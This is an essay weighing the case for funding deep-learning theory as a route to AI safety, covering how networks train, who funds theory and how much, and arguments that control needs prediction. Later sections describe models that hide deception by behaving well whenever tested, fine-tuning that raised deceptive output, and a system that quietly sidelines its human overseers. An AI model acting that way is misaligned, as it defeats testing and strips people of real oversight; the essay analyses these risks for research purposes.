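# Funding deep-learning theory as a way to make AI safer

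## What a neural network learns and what a theory would explain

Deep learning is the method behind most of today's AI systems, from chatbots to image generators. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, and deep learning adjusts those values until the network does well on examples. Engineers choose the examples and the adjustment procedure, but they do not write the rules that the finished network follows and often cannot state them afterwards.

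Deep-learning theory is research that seeks general, testable explanations of how neural networks train, what they come to represent and how they behave on new inputs. The theory is much less developed than the technology it tries to explain. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory is emerging, but concede that practitioners found most of their methods by trial and error and make little use of theory in their daily work. Some researchers and funders think this gap makes advanced AI unsafe and that funding theory would therefore make it safer. Others reply that the research is slow and little used, or that it mainly benefits the companies already in the lead.

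### How training works

Telling cats from dogs is a good small example because people find it easy, but nobody knows how to write down the rule. *Asirra* (Elson, Douceur and colleagues, 2007) proposed using the task to keep automated programs off websites by asking visitors to pick out the cats among 12 photographs. People managed this 99.6% of the time. The designers expected a computer to have at most a 1 in 54,000 chance of passing, barring a major advance in machine vision.

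*On Binary Classification with Single-Layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) reports that a program using colour and texture measurements classified 82.7% of the photographs correctly, and a later one using a neural network classified 98.9% correctly. If errors are independent, the first program would get all 12 photographs right about 10% of the time and the second about 88%.

Training such a network takes four ingredients, one of which is the network itself. A colour photograph of the average size in that collection is a list of about 436,000 numbers. The network's first layer multiplies these numbers by adjustable values called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the new numbers, called activations, to the next layer, which does the same. The last layer outputs a single number between 0 and 1, which the engineer reads as the probability that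 the picture shows a dog. This number is useless at first because the weights start out random.

The data here are 25,000 photographs with correct labels. The loss measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and training reduces it. For a photograph of a dog, a common choice of loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to "dog". The loss is 0.11 when *p* is 0.9, 0.69 when *p* is 0.5, and 2.30 when *p* is 0.1. The loss *L* of the whole network is the average over all the photographs.

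The learning rule is usually some version of gradient descent. For every weight, the computer works out how the loss would change if that weight went up slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weights = old weights − η × (slope of *L* at the old weights)

Here η is the learning rate, a hyperparameter, or setting the engineer picks before training. The computer repeats this step many thousands of times, typically on a small batch of photographs each time. The procedure contains no instructions about ears or whiskers.

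Large language models are trained by the same procedure at a much larger scale, with hundreds of billions of weights and trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The first and longest stage is pretraining, in which the loss measures how badly the network predicts the next token of ordinary text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with helpful answers. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) points out that most methods for making a model do what people want work this way, including those that use human ratings. Developers therefore change what forms inside the network only indirectly, by changing what it trains on.

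### Concepts, features and generalization

A concept is a property of the world or of text, such as "cat" or "insecure code", that a network learns to distinguish and use. A feature is the pattern inside the network that represents the concept. Researchers often use the working assumption that a feature is a direction. The activations at one layer are a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions, and moving that point in one direction might make the network treat the picture as more dog-like. Simon and colleagues list the formal definition of a feature among the field's open problems.

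Feature learning is the process by which training changes a network's internal representations, as opposed to reweighting fixed ones. The two cat-and-dog programs roughly illustrate this contrast. In the weaker one, people chose in advance to measure colour and texture, and training only decided how much each measurement should count. In a neural network, training can also shape the measurements, though it does not always do so. Theorists can set up very wide networks whose internal activations hardly change while the output still comes to fit the data, a regime they call "lazy". This regime is far easier to analyse than the "rich" regime, in which features form, but a theory of how networks learn concepts would need to explain the rich one.

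Generalization is how a trained network behaves on inputs it was not trained on. To test it, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Not to Learn*, sorted photographs of dogs and cats by the animals' colour, set aside ambiguous ones such as dalmatians, and made one training set of bright dogs and dark cats and another of dark dogs and bright cats. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Network Randomization*, trained a standard image network on bright dogs and dark cats and tested it on the reverse. They compared ordinary training with several methods that alter the photographs during training, including their own, which passes the photographs through a layer of constantly changing random weights.

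| Training method | Bright dogs, dark cats (the training set) | Dark dogs, bright cats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 40.3% |
| Colours greyed out | 96.4% | 70.9% |
| Random layer | 95.9% | 84.4% |

After ordinary training, the network did worse than chance on the photographs with reversed colours. A rule based only on colour would have got nearly all of them wrong, so the network had evidently learned something about shape too, but not enough. Kim and colleagues explain that many different rules fit such training data perfectly, and that a network is likely to use colour because it is simple to extract.

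The middle column is troubling for a safety engineer because its three scores are nearly the same, and nobody who saw only those scores could tell which network would fail. In this case the researchers knew to look for the shortcut because they had planted it.

### Why full access does not give prediction

Simon and colleagues stress that an experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient at every step of training, and that the equation governing the process is in the code. Neuroscientists have nothing like this access to a brain. Simon and colleagues say training is still hard to explain because it is so complex. Billions of weights change together, each one's effect depends on the others, and the hyperparameters alter the course of training in subtle ways. The data are also hard to explain, because anyone can read the training examples but nobody has a simple description of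 the patterns in them.

Some quantities are still predictable. Within one family of networks, the final loss follows a scaling law, an empirical formula in the network's size, the amount of data and the computing power. A company can therefore estimate the loss of an expensive training run beforehand, but it cannot tell from the formula which of the many low-loss networks it will get. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare AI developers to chemical engineers, who control ingredients and conditions to get the product they want, but add that AI developers do not know the exact properties and capabilities of their product in advance. Daniel Kunin, in an April 2026 interview with Imbue, an AI company that funds this kind of theory, preferred a comparison with bridge building, saying that a civil engineer designs the bridge itself, while a machine-learning engineer designs only the process that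 produces the model.

A trained language model can behave very differently from what its developers intended. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated an earlier experiment by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with undisclosed security holes and then testing it on other matters. Misbehaviour rose on all six benchmarks, by 23.1 percentage points on deception and 19.5 on a test of truthfulness. The researchers also fine-tuned models from four other families, with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, using two random seeds for each (a seed fixes the chance elements of a run). They counted the effect as consistent only if it appeared under both seeds. Models that started out better aligned tended to deteriorate more, with a correlation of 0.60 in magnitude that persisted after controlling for model size. The researchers suggest that deception rose most because handing over flawed code without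 a warning resembles deception. That may well be right, but it explains the result only after the fact, and no accepted theory would have predicted those figures.

### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon and colleagues compare three levels of neural network research to physics, biology and psychology. The theory of training corresponds to physics. Their version of it, which they call "learning mechanics", deals with measurable quantities such as the loss, the learning rate and the aggregate movement of the weights. Mechanistic interpretability, which examines a trained network's internals to find the features and computations behind its behaviour, corresponds to biology. The study of what a model does, including its capabilities, personality and goals, corresponds to psychology.

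Suppose a safety engineer is responsible for the cat-and-dog network. The easiest method to start with is psychology: show the network dark dogs and bright cats and count its mistakes. This can settle whether the network relies on brightness, but it won't reveal shortcuts that nobody thought to test. With interpretability, the engineer could search inside the network for a feature that tracks brightness and check whether the answer depends on it, perhaps without needing the right photographs. Both methods require a network that is at least partly trained. A mature theory of training might let the engineer work out from the data and settings, before training, that the network would rely on colour rather than shape, and how to change the mix of photographs to prevent this.

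That last ability does not exist yet for networks of practical interest, and a mechanics of learning may never supply it alone. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that such a theory will be too low-level to answer questions of meaning by itself. It could predict the loss curve of the cat-and-dog network exactly and contain no concept of "dog". They look to interpretability to connect the mechanics to meaning, and they hope that theory will in return help justify interpretability's assumptions about features. In the Imbue interview, Jamie Simon argued for having both, using the brain as an example. Quantum physics is a poor way to explain thought, he said, but nobody can explain why neurons fire without atomic physics.

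### The argument for paying for theory

Put together from the writings of several advocates, the argument for funding runs as follows.

1. Powerful AI must be reliably controlled.
2. Reliable control requires predicting what training will produce.
3. Such prediction requires a theory of how networks learn concepts.
4. That theory lags far behind practice.
5. The market underfunds it.

Therefore philanthropies and governments should pay for it.

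Most people in this debate accept premise 1, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues presume it. The argument depends mainly on premises 2 and 3. In Imbue's *Can we develop theoretical explanations for today's AI systems?* (2023), the theorist Mikhail Belkin states them bluntly, calling a mathematical theory of deep learning "a prerequisite for managing risk". He meant the kind of theory that physicists and engineers use, with precise measurable quantities and mathematical descriptions of their patterns, and did not insist on rigorous theorems. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reach a similar position through singular learning theory, a Bayesian account of which solutions a network favours. Hoogland's *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025) adds the historical argument that engineers needed a science of steam engines to prevent disasters.

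Those who think that building and testing are enough reject premise 2 or premise 3. They think a developer can control a system by watching it closely and correcting it, or can learn to predict it from experience without deep theory. The cat-and-dog experiment gives them some support. Lee and colleagues used a practical trick to raise the score on reversed colours from 40.3% to 84.4%, without a general theory of feature learning. But they did need to know what kind of failure they were guarding against. The history of older technologies also bears on these two premises, since it may show whether safety had to wait for theory. So does whether theory has yet given anyone better control of an AI system.

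The advocates differ in tone on premise 4. Belkin (2021) wrote in *Fit without fear* that theory had lagged far behind practice but that the gap was gradually starting to close. Surya Ganguli, the Stanford physicist who directs a Simons Foundation collaboration on the physics of learning, said at its launch that people still do not understand what AI tools are doing inside. A wide gap between theory and practice is a reason to fund theory, but if the gap has stayed wide through decades of effort, that is some evidence that funding does not close it quickly.

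People usually defend premise 5 by arguing that a company cannot stop its rivals from using openly published theory, and so will pay for less of it than its value to everyone would justify. Ganguli argued in Stanford University's *Three reasons why universities are crucial for understanding AI* that the work belongs in academia, where researchers can share what they learn. Public and charitable funders already support it. In one programme, NSF, the US government's science agency, and the Simons Foundation support teams with $10 million each over five years. The large AI companies also pay for some of this research. Simon noted in the Imbue interview that they run sizeable teams to study how hyperparameters should change as models grow, because the answer affects how good the next model is. The premise is therefore more plausible for theory that would make models safer than for theory that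 would make them cheaper to train, and it is not obvious that anyone can fund safety theory without also producing theory that makes training cheaper.

Some critics expect the benefits to go to incumbents, the few companies that already train the most capable models. These critics can accept all five premises and still reject the conclusion if they think published theory would do more to help those companies build faster than to help anyone control what they build. Others can reject the conclusion because they doubt the timing. It also depends on a premise missing from the list, that more money now would produce a usable theory before the systems it is meant to control arrive.

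## Who pays for deep-learning theory, and how much

Most of the traceable money for deep-learning theory comes from US government agencies and the Simons Foundation, a private charity, which give it mainly to advance science. Safety funders spend comparable sums, but theory is only one of many kinds of research they support. A funder's purpose matters to the case for funding theory because a grant to explain why networks work so well may never address the questions relevant to controlling them.

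### Grants for science

The US Office of Naval Research gave $7.5 million over five years to researchers at seven universities, led by the engineer Richard Baraniuk of Rice University. JPT's *Researchers Set Sights on Theory of Deep Learning*, published during the COVID-19 pandemic, describes their goal as a theory based on rigorous mathematical principles. The mathematical part of the work addressed how millions of artificial neurons fit together, which nobody understood even though a single neuron is easy to describe. The statistical part dealt with how well a network performs when its inputs and settings vary at random. Moshe Vardi, also of Rice, led another part on formal verification, a set of techniques for checking that a system too large to inspect piece by piece does what it should.

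Baraniuk wanted principles that would let engineers predict a network's performance before building it. This is close to the goal of funding theory to make AI safer, although his examples were robots, driverless cars and systems that decide on loans or prison terms, and the sponsor was a military that needs reliable equipment.

In August 2020 NSF and the Simons Foundation awarded $10 million over five years to a team led by Peter Bartlett at Berkeley, one of two teams in their joint programme, according to BigDATAwire's *UC Berkeley to Lead $10M NSF/Simons Foundation Project* (2020). Mikhail Belkin, who calls theory a prerequisite for managing risk, is a member. The team's agenda, set out in the Simons Foundation's *NSF-Simons Research Collaborations on the Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning*, starts from three hypotheses:

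- Having far more weights than the data seem to require makes a network easier to train.
- A network that fits its training data perfectly can still generalize, because the training procedure itself favours some solutions over others.
- Many layers let a network build complicated representations out of simpler ones.

These are all hypotheses about why deep learning succeeds. The other team, led by René Vidal at Johns Hopkins University, focused more on failure and set out to design networks with guaranteed robustness, interpretability and confidence. The foundation now lists the programme as closed. A five-year award from 2020 would have ended in 2025.

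The Simons Foundation's newer program is the Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation, which Surya Ganguli has directed since its launch in August 2025. The foundation pays such collaborations up to $2 million a year for four years, including university overheads, and may extend them for another three. That comes to at most $8 million over four years, or $14 million over seven if the extension is funded at the same rate.

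Accounts differ on how many principal investigators (the senior researchers responsible for a grant) share this money. OneNeuro's *Four Johns Hopkins scholars selected for Simons Foundation collaborations* (2025) gives the number as 22. The foundation's launch announcement names 17 people (Ganguli as director and 16 principal investigators). 17 is the better figure for the launch because the foundation awards the grants and lists every name. The higher number may include people who joined later or hold another role, but OneNeuro names only the two members from Johns Hopkins. An even split would give each of the 17 about $118,000 a year, perhaps enough to fund one junior researcher.

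Pehlevan Group's *Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation* (2025), from a member's laboratory at Harvard, says the collaboration aims to "understand and improve" how large networks learn, compute, scale, reason and imagine. Neither that statement nor the foundation's mentions safety, and the word "improve" is likely to worry critics who expect published theory to help the incumbents.

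### NSF and DARPA since 2024

NSF's dedicated programme is now Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence (MFAI). In the call for proposals, also titled *Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), NSF expected to spend up to $8.5 million a year on new awards. Each competition could produce up to 15 awards of $500,000 to $1.5 million over three years. Only US universities and non-profit bodies may apply, and nobody whose main job is at a company may lead a project. Four NSF directorates, its large research departments, share the cost: mathematics and physical sciences, computing, engineering, and social sciences.

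NSF justified the programme partly by predicting that gaps in mathematical understanding would soon limit progress in AI, which has not happened so far. NSF also hoped for methods that need less data and computing, and for provably reliable systems. One award, *Mathematical Frontiers of Generative AI*, provides $200,000 to find out when and why the largest models are so effective, and to overcome the limits of brute-force scale. Such research could produce something useful for safety, but its main purpose is to understand and improve what AI can do.

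Funding for MFAI has been in dispute since 2025. The American Statistical Association's *FY26 NIH, NSF, and AHRQ Budget Developments* (2025) reports that NSF's mathematics division had about $248 million in fiscal year 2025, and that the administration requested $56.8 million for 2026, a cut of 77%. (The US government's fiscal year ends on 30 September.) Congress instead gave NSF $8.75 billion for 2026 and kept the agency's research account at its 2024 level, about $7.2 billion, according to Widder (2026) in *IMHO*.

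Much of the cut happened anyway, because NSF moved money within that account. Widder estimates that the six older research directorates together lost $860 million, or 16%, compared with 2024, while a newer directorate for technology and partnerships grew by 46%. All four sponsors of MFAI are among the six, and each lost more than 5%. Engineering lost 17% and social sciences 40%, and NSF leaders have told staff that they will dissolve the social sciences directorate. Eos' *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets* describes a memo of 18 June 2026 to one unit of the mathematics and physical sciences directorate. The memo cut the unit's $260 million budget by 30% and told managers to pull back awards they had already recommended.

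Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026) quotes an October New York Times report that NSF had withheld $1.4 billion in research money over the past year, about a fifth of its main research budget. This figure is money held back, while Widder's is a change in planned budgets, so the two should not be added together.

None of these figures covers deep-learning theory alone. The federal grants listing, NSF's *Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence (MFAI)* (2024), still shows $8.5 million for MFAI, but the last of the program's three deadlines passed on 9 October 2026, the listing was archived a month later, and NSF has posted no fourth deadline. What happens next depends largely on the 2027 budget. The administration's request would cut mathematics and physical sciences by 67%, computing by 63% and engineering by 75%, according to the American Institute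 of Physics, and reduce the number of NSF research grants from 5,800 in 2025 to 2,100. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that House appropriators backed a 20% cut to NSF while Senate appropriators proposed a modest increase, with a deadline of 11 December.

General cuts to mathematics funding matter here even when they spare AI programmes, because that funding helps train the people who become theorists. Scientific American's *Math Is Quietly in Crisis over NSF Funding Cuts* explains that mathematics grants go largely to workshops, institutes and the pay of early-career researchers. The American Mathematical Society has offered $1 million in emergency grants to programmes that lost federal support or are waiting to hear, a small sum compared with the $248 million a year that the NSF's mathematics division spent.

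DARPA, the US military's agency for advanced research, takes a more practical approach. DARPA (2024) announced a programme called Artificial Intelligence Quantified to test whether mathematical foundations, together with better measurement and modelling, can guarantee what an AI system will be able to do, when, and why. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* argues that quizzing an AI system as one would quiz a person shows little, because its answers may change when someone rewords the question, so guarantees about generalization need mathematics. The cost of the whole programme is unclear. *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025), by the contractor Kitware, reports a $3.7 million contract, but that pays for an evaluation framework and testing more than for theory.

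DARPA's *AI Forge* describes another programme, which will pay university researchers for work that includes the scientific foundations of AI that can withstand deliberate attack. DARPA plans to revisit its list of challenges every six months to keep up with the field. That schedule suits a military customer but is a poor fit for theory that may take a decade to develop.

### Grants for safety

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) leads the Alignment Project, the largest of the recent safety funds that cover learning theory. Alignment here means making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. The project started in July 2025 with over £15 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that new partners had brought the total to £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon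 Web Services also back the project, as do charities and government bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia.

UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000 if the full £27 million was awarded. Unlike the science programmes above, this one required applicants to show that their work would help prevent AI systems from attempting dangerous actions or carrying them out.

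Learning theory was one of the project's research areas. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* orders the areas roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. My Research Connect's copy of the call, *AISI Alignment Project*, lists learning theory fifth, after cryptography, computational complexity, economics and probabilistic methods. So a "theoretical" grant from the project might fund a proof about how two AI systems should debate each other that doesn't address how either was trained.

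UK AISI's announcement does not break the 60 grants down by field, so it is unclear how many are theoretical. It describes three projects to show the range. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system meant to be safe by design. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of rules, incentives and information to AI. The physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are trying to make training more predictable. The economists' project is theoretical, but only the physicists' is plainly deep-learning theory.

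That project is very close to the bet that the advocates propose. An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, and gradient descent is the simplest example. Ordinary optimisers produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent, which is designed to follow a known probability distribution. In principle, a researcher could then work out how likely each kind of solution is and change those probabilities.

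The grant pays for tests of this at a meaningful scale. One aim is to steer training towards complex solutions that are aligned and away from simpler ones that are not. The cat-and-dog network's reliance on colour was a small-scale example of the same problem. The researchers will also test whether a change to the attention blocks of a transformer, the standard design for language models, can speed up training and improve performance. A single grant can therefore serve both safety and capability. Silverstein and Ganguli are also members of the Simons collaboration, so the same people sometimes receive both science money and safety money.

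The Alignment Project's second round did not open as planned. In February 2026 the UK government promised, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, that it would open in the summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* was later changed to say that applications are closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though the institute expects to run other academic grant programmes. It gives no reason. This matters more to theorists than the size of the first round, because people who might have moved into the field had been told to expect regular funding.

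CIFAR, a Canadian research charity, has made a smaller contribution to the same effort. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports four new projects that draw on fields such as game theory, statistics and physics, at up to $165,000 a year each, presumably in Canadian dollars. CIFAR is one of the Alignment Project's partners, so its $1 million may already be part of the £27 million.

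In 2026 Schmidt Sciences, a US philanthropy, ran a call for proposals named Science of Trustworthy AI, offering grants of up to $1 million, and larger ones of $1 million to $5 million or more, for one to three years. Proposals were due on 17 May, with decisions to follow in the summer. Part of the agenda is close to a request for deep-learning theory that serves safety. It covers why today's training methods still produce models with goals that fail in new conditions, and interventions that control what a system learns as well as what it outputs. The call also covers evaluation, the oversight of superhuman systems and the risks of many AI systems interacting, so the share for theory could be large or close to nothing. Schmidt Sciences set no overall budget for the call.

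Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has been the largest philanthropic funder of technical alignment. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put its grants for alignment and oversight projects at around $12 million in the year before the Alignment Project began (Open Philanthropy was also Transformer's main funder). Theory would be some fraction of this. Transformer also points to a bigger British programme, the £59 million Safeguarded AI project of ARIA, a government research agency. That programme involves plenty of mathematics, but it does not study how networks learn.

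Spending by small organisations is harder to estimate. Timaeus, a research group that works on singular learning theory, and Imbue are both important to a field of this size, but figures for what either spends on theory are not readily available.

### Set against one company's spending

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, allows a rare comparison because it had to disclose its accounts before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) puts the company's 2025 operating expenses at $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for computing and infrastructure. The table below compares that single year's spending with the full multi-year value of the grants. The grant figures are high estimates because they assume that NSF spends the maximum in all three MFAI competitions and that both NSF–Simons teams received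 $10 million. Pounds are converted at the rate Transformer used, about $1.33.

| Spending | Period | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Office of Naval Research grant | five years | $7.5 million |
| NSF–Simons, two teams | five years | $20 million |
| Simons physics of learning | first four years | up to $8 million |
| NSF's MFAI | three competitions | up to $25.5 million |
| **Science grants together** | | **up to $61 million** |
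| Alignment Project, all fields | first round | about $36 million |
| Coefficient Giving, all technical alignment | one year | about $12 million |
| **Anthropic's computing and infrastructure** | **2025 alone** | **$7,330 million** |

Anthropic spent about $20 million a day on computing in 2025. The science grants, some of which run for five years, would have covered three days of that. Adding the two safety funds, which mostly pay for work other than deep-learning theory, brings the total to $109 million, or between five and six days. Including all of ARIA's programme would still bring it to less than ten days. The gap is growing. Almazora reports that Anthropic had committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade. A month later, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the commitments at roughly $800 billion.

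These figures support premise 5, that the market underfunds theory, less than they seem to. Much of Anthropic's computing presumably serves paying customers, so the $7.33 billion is not a research budget. Theory also costs little, since a theorist needs only a salary, some students and a modest number of chips. A field with a few hundred suitable people could not sensibly absorb a billion dollars next year. The comparison does show that money is not a hard limit, because a sum that would transform the field would be a very small part of one company's spending. It does not show what an additional grant would achieve.

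The grants side of the table is also incomplete. It omits Schmidt Sciences and DARPA because totals were not available, as well as ordinary grants to individual researchers, the general-purpose institutes that NSF supports, and funders in most other countries. Universities also pay many theorists' salaries directly, in return for teaching, and that money would not appear in any grant database. Total public and charitable support could easily be several times the $61 million.

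The largest unknown is how much the companies themselves spend on theory. Jamie Simon has said that they run sizeable teams on how hyperparameters should change with scale, which suggests substantial spending, but the teams' budgets and many of their results are not public. Anthropic's expenses other than computing were about $5.3 billion in 2025. That would include researchers' pay, but the reported accounts don't list theory separately. If 1% of it went to explaining how networks learn, that would be $53 million in one year, nearly as much as all the science grants in the table combined.

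## The case that reliable control needs a theory of learning

Mikhail Belkin's 2023 essay "The necessity of machine learning theory in mitigating AI risk" defends premises 2 and 3, that control requires prediction and that prediction requires theory. In the passages that Imbue quotes, he finds it "difficult to see" how people could guide systems of human-like complexity in socially acceptable ways, or counter them in adversarial situations, without understanding their principles. The systems to be countered would presumably belong to someone else.

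This is weak support for a claim of necessity, since someone may yet find a way. Belkin argues more convincingly for a different claim, that a theory is possible. He thinks deep learning works because of fundamental patterns in data, which he compares to gravity in the solar system, rather than lucky coincidences in particular cases. If every network worked for a different reason, a theory would have nothing general to describe. Simon and colleagues report that image generators with quite different designs produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise, which is some evidence for Belkin's view.

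### What tests cannot establish

Developers could test a finished system instead of predicting its behavior, so the case for theory rests partly on the limits of testing. One limit is the number of trials needed to show that failures are rare. If a system gets through *n* independent trials without failing, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. *ML for Safety Engineering* (Dietterich, 2025) gives one death in 100 million hours as the acceptable risk for a heavy truck on a freeway. Showing this by road tests alone would take about 300 million hours without a death, or a thousand trucks driving day and night for 34 years.

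The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Dietterich points out that the guarantees of traditional learning theory have the same weakness, because they hold only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data. Testing the cat-and-dog network on a million more photographs of bright dogs and dark cats would not have exposed its fault.

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, is concerned with a harder case, in which the system itself behaves differently when tested. His research agenda, *Science of Deep Learning*, defines the field as "understanding DL systems and how they learn concepts". Researchers in this field state a precise hypothesis about a phenomenon, then test and refine it. Hobbhahn asks, for instance, whether people could predict some of a model's capabilities from general facts about its training, before looking at the model. He also asks whether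 fine-tuning on human ratings gives a model the intended goal or only a crude substitute. He leaves out questions he thinks have little to do with safety, such as how popular optimisers differ.

He argues against relying on tests because larger models gain abilities that smaller ones lack. Small language models could not add two-digit numbers, for example, but larger ones could. Deception might appear in the same way. Suppose a small model is honest and one a hundred times larger is deceptive, meaning that it seems aligned but pursues other goals when it has the chance. Tests of the small model are accurate but do not apply to the large one. Testing the large model does not help either, because it behaves well whenever it is tested. The evidence has to come from inside the model, or from a theory that predicts when deception becomes likely, based on the model's size, data and training method.

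Even imperfect deception can defeat a tester. A model that would misbehave in 1% of real situations, but recognises 99% of tests and behaves well in those, would fail one test in 10,000. A tester who ran 3,000 tests would see no failures about three times in four, and in that case would conclude that the failure rate was below 0.1% when it was actually 1%.

Hobbhahn's argument works against tests of a model's outputs, but it does not rule out tests that the model cannot tell from real use, or close monitoring after release. It also makes a theory of when deception appears hard to check, because researchers could not trust the tests that identify actual cases of deception in the models that matter most. They would have to check the theory on small models that they had deliberately trained to deceive, or on abilities that are easy to measure, and then trust that it extrapolates.

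Hobbhahn thinks the field should first aim for decent educated guesses, and he would accept a theory stated in words if it predicted well. He was confident that an ordinary image classifier would never be dangerous, and he expected reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions, to produce systems that pursue goals. He did not know what to expect from hybrids of reinforcement learning and text-style prediction. Today's reasoning models combine the two, though in a different way from the hybrids he had in mind, so the typical model is now close to the case he was unsure about.

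### From training data to behaviour

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give the most detailed argument for theory. They start by arguing that most alignment methods work by changing the data a model learns from, even methods that look as different as collecting human ratings and having a model criticise its own answers against a list of written principles.

Training data shape the structure inside a network. The weights start out random, so any organisation they end up with comes from training. The network tends to learn the dominant patterns in the data first. For example, small language models learn which word often follows which before they learn to match nested brackets.

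The data do not fully determine that structure, however. As with the cat-and-dog photographs, different rules can fit the same data, which researchers call underspecification. Belkin describes a benefit of this in networks with more weights than they need to fit their data, where the extra weights make it possible to select a good solution among the many that fit. They also make it possible to end up with a bad solution that fits the data equally well.

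Finally, the structure determines what the network does with new inputs. Two networks can therefore give the same outputs on every training example but different outputs on new inputs. Developers choose the data and care about the resulting behaviour, but they do not understand the steps between.

A toy example shows how this happens. An assistant should comply with harmless requests and refuse harmful ones. It receives two measurements of each request. Harmlessness is +1 for a harmless request and −1 for a harmful one. Politeness is +3 for a polite request and −3 for a rude one, with larger numbers because manners are easier to detect. The assistant computes

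output = *w*₁ × harmlessness + *w*₂ × politeness

and complies if the output is positive. The target is +1 for harmless requests and −1 for harmful ones, and the loss is the average squared distance from the target. In the training data every harmless request happens to be polite and every harmful one rude. Any weights with *w*₁ + 3*w*₂ = 1 then fit the data perfectly.

| Weights (*w*₁, *w*₂) | Polite, harmless (in training) | Rude, harmful (in training) | Polite, harmful (new) |
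| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmlessness only (1, 0) | +1 | −1 | −1, refuses |
| Politeness only (0, ⅓) | +1 | −1 | +1, complies |
| Found by gradient descent (0.1, 0.3) | +1 | −1 | +0.8, complies |

The last row follows from a short calculation. If both weights start at zero, each step of gradient descent changes *w*₂ three times as much as *w*₁, because the politeness signal is three times as strong. The weights therefore stay in the ratio 1 to 3, and the only pair in that ratio that fits the data is 0.1 and 0.3. If harmlessness had the stronger signal instead, the weights would be 0.3 and 0.1, and the assistant would refuse the polite, harmful request with an output of −0.8. An engineer who knew this could predict before training whether the assistant would refuse that request, but could not tell from the loss alone even after training, since the loss is zero in every row.

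The natural remedy is to add counterexamples. Suppose that manners and harmlessness disagree in 1% of the training requests. Only the right rule, with weights (1, 0), now fits the data perfectly, but gradient descent still first learns to rely on manners. If the steps are small, the loss has fallen by about 96% when the assistant's output on ordinary requests comes within 10% of the target, and an engineer might well stop training there. The assistant takes more than 60 times as long to start refusing polite, harmful requests. If 10% of the requests are counterexamples, the refusals start about ten times sooner.

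Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through singular learning theory, which implies that training can favor a simple solution with a higher loss over a complex one with a lower loss while data are limited. This worries them because human values involve many special rules and fine distinctions, so a solution that mostly follows those values may be much simpler than one that follows them fully. They also cite research showing that a little further training can easily undo a model's safety training, which suggests to them that safety training creates only shallow structures.

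Some of the patterns they fear might be true, so better labels would not remove them. Daniel Murfet, one of them, gives an example he calls the "Queen's dilemma", in which a superhuman system learns that humans make comparatively poor decisions. It gradually sidelines them without ever openly contradicting them, until they oversee it only in form.

The toy calculation is a complete theory of one very small system, and the advocates hope for a comparable theory of large ones. But the toy system's two measurements are fixed in advance, while a large network forms its own. The toy system's training requests are also fixed. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning a system's actions affect the data it learns from next, so a theory that takes the data as given would not cover this kind of training.

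The argument from Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues is strongest on underspecification. Its step from structure to behaviour is close to a truism, since a network's weights and input together fix its output probabilities. The argument also requires that people can understand the structure well enough to predict more than they would learn by sampling the behaviour. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude only that people need a deep understanding of data and structure *if* they want to solve alignment by shaping the data. A developer who relies instead on limiting what a system can do, or on monitoring it and intervening, can accept every step of the argument and still not need the theory.

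### Regulation and open research

Simon and colleagues expect that AI will need some form of regulation, and argue that a technology is hard to regulate when nobody can clearly describe it. They hope that theory will identify the relevant variables and mechanisms in large models. In Imbue's *Learning Mechanics*, the April 2026 interview, Jamie Simon says these variables should improve on raw statistics, such as the number of tokens a model trained on or the computing it needs each time it runs. In the toy example, such figures may not distinguish the assistant that complies with the polite, harmful request from the one that refuses it, because the two have the same number of weights and could have trained on the same number of examples. Daniel Kunin adds that tracing how particular texts influenced a finished model would help with regulation and copyright disputes.

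Simon also says he is never quite sure how central to make this motive in his work, and his caution seems right. A regulator needs a quantity that tracks danger, such as a score on a test of hacking ability, and might find one by trial and error. Theory would matter most when models changed so much that the old score no longer tracked the danger, because theory could explain why the score had worked before.

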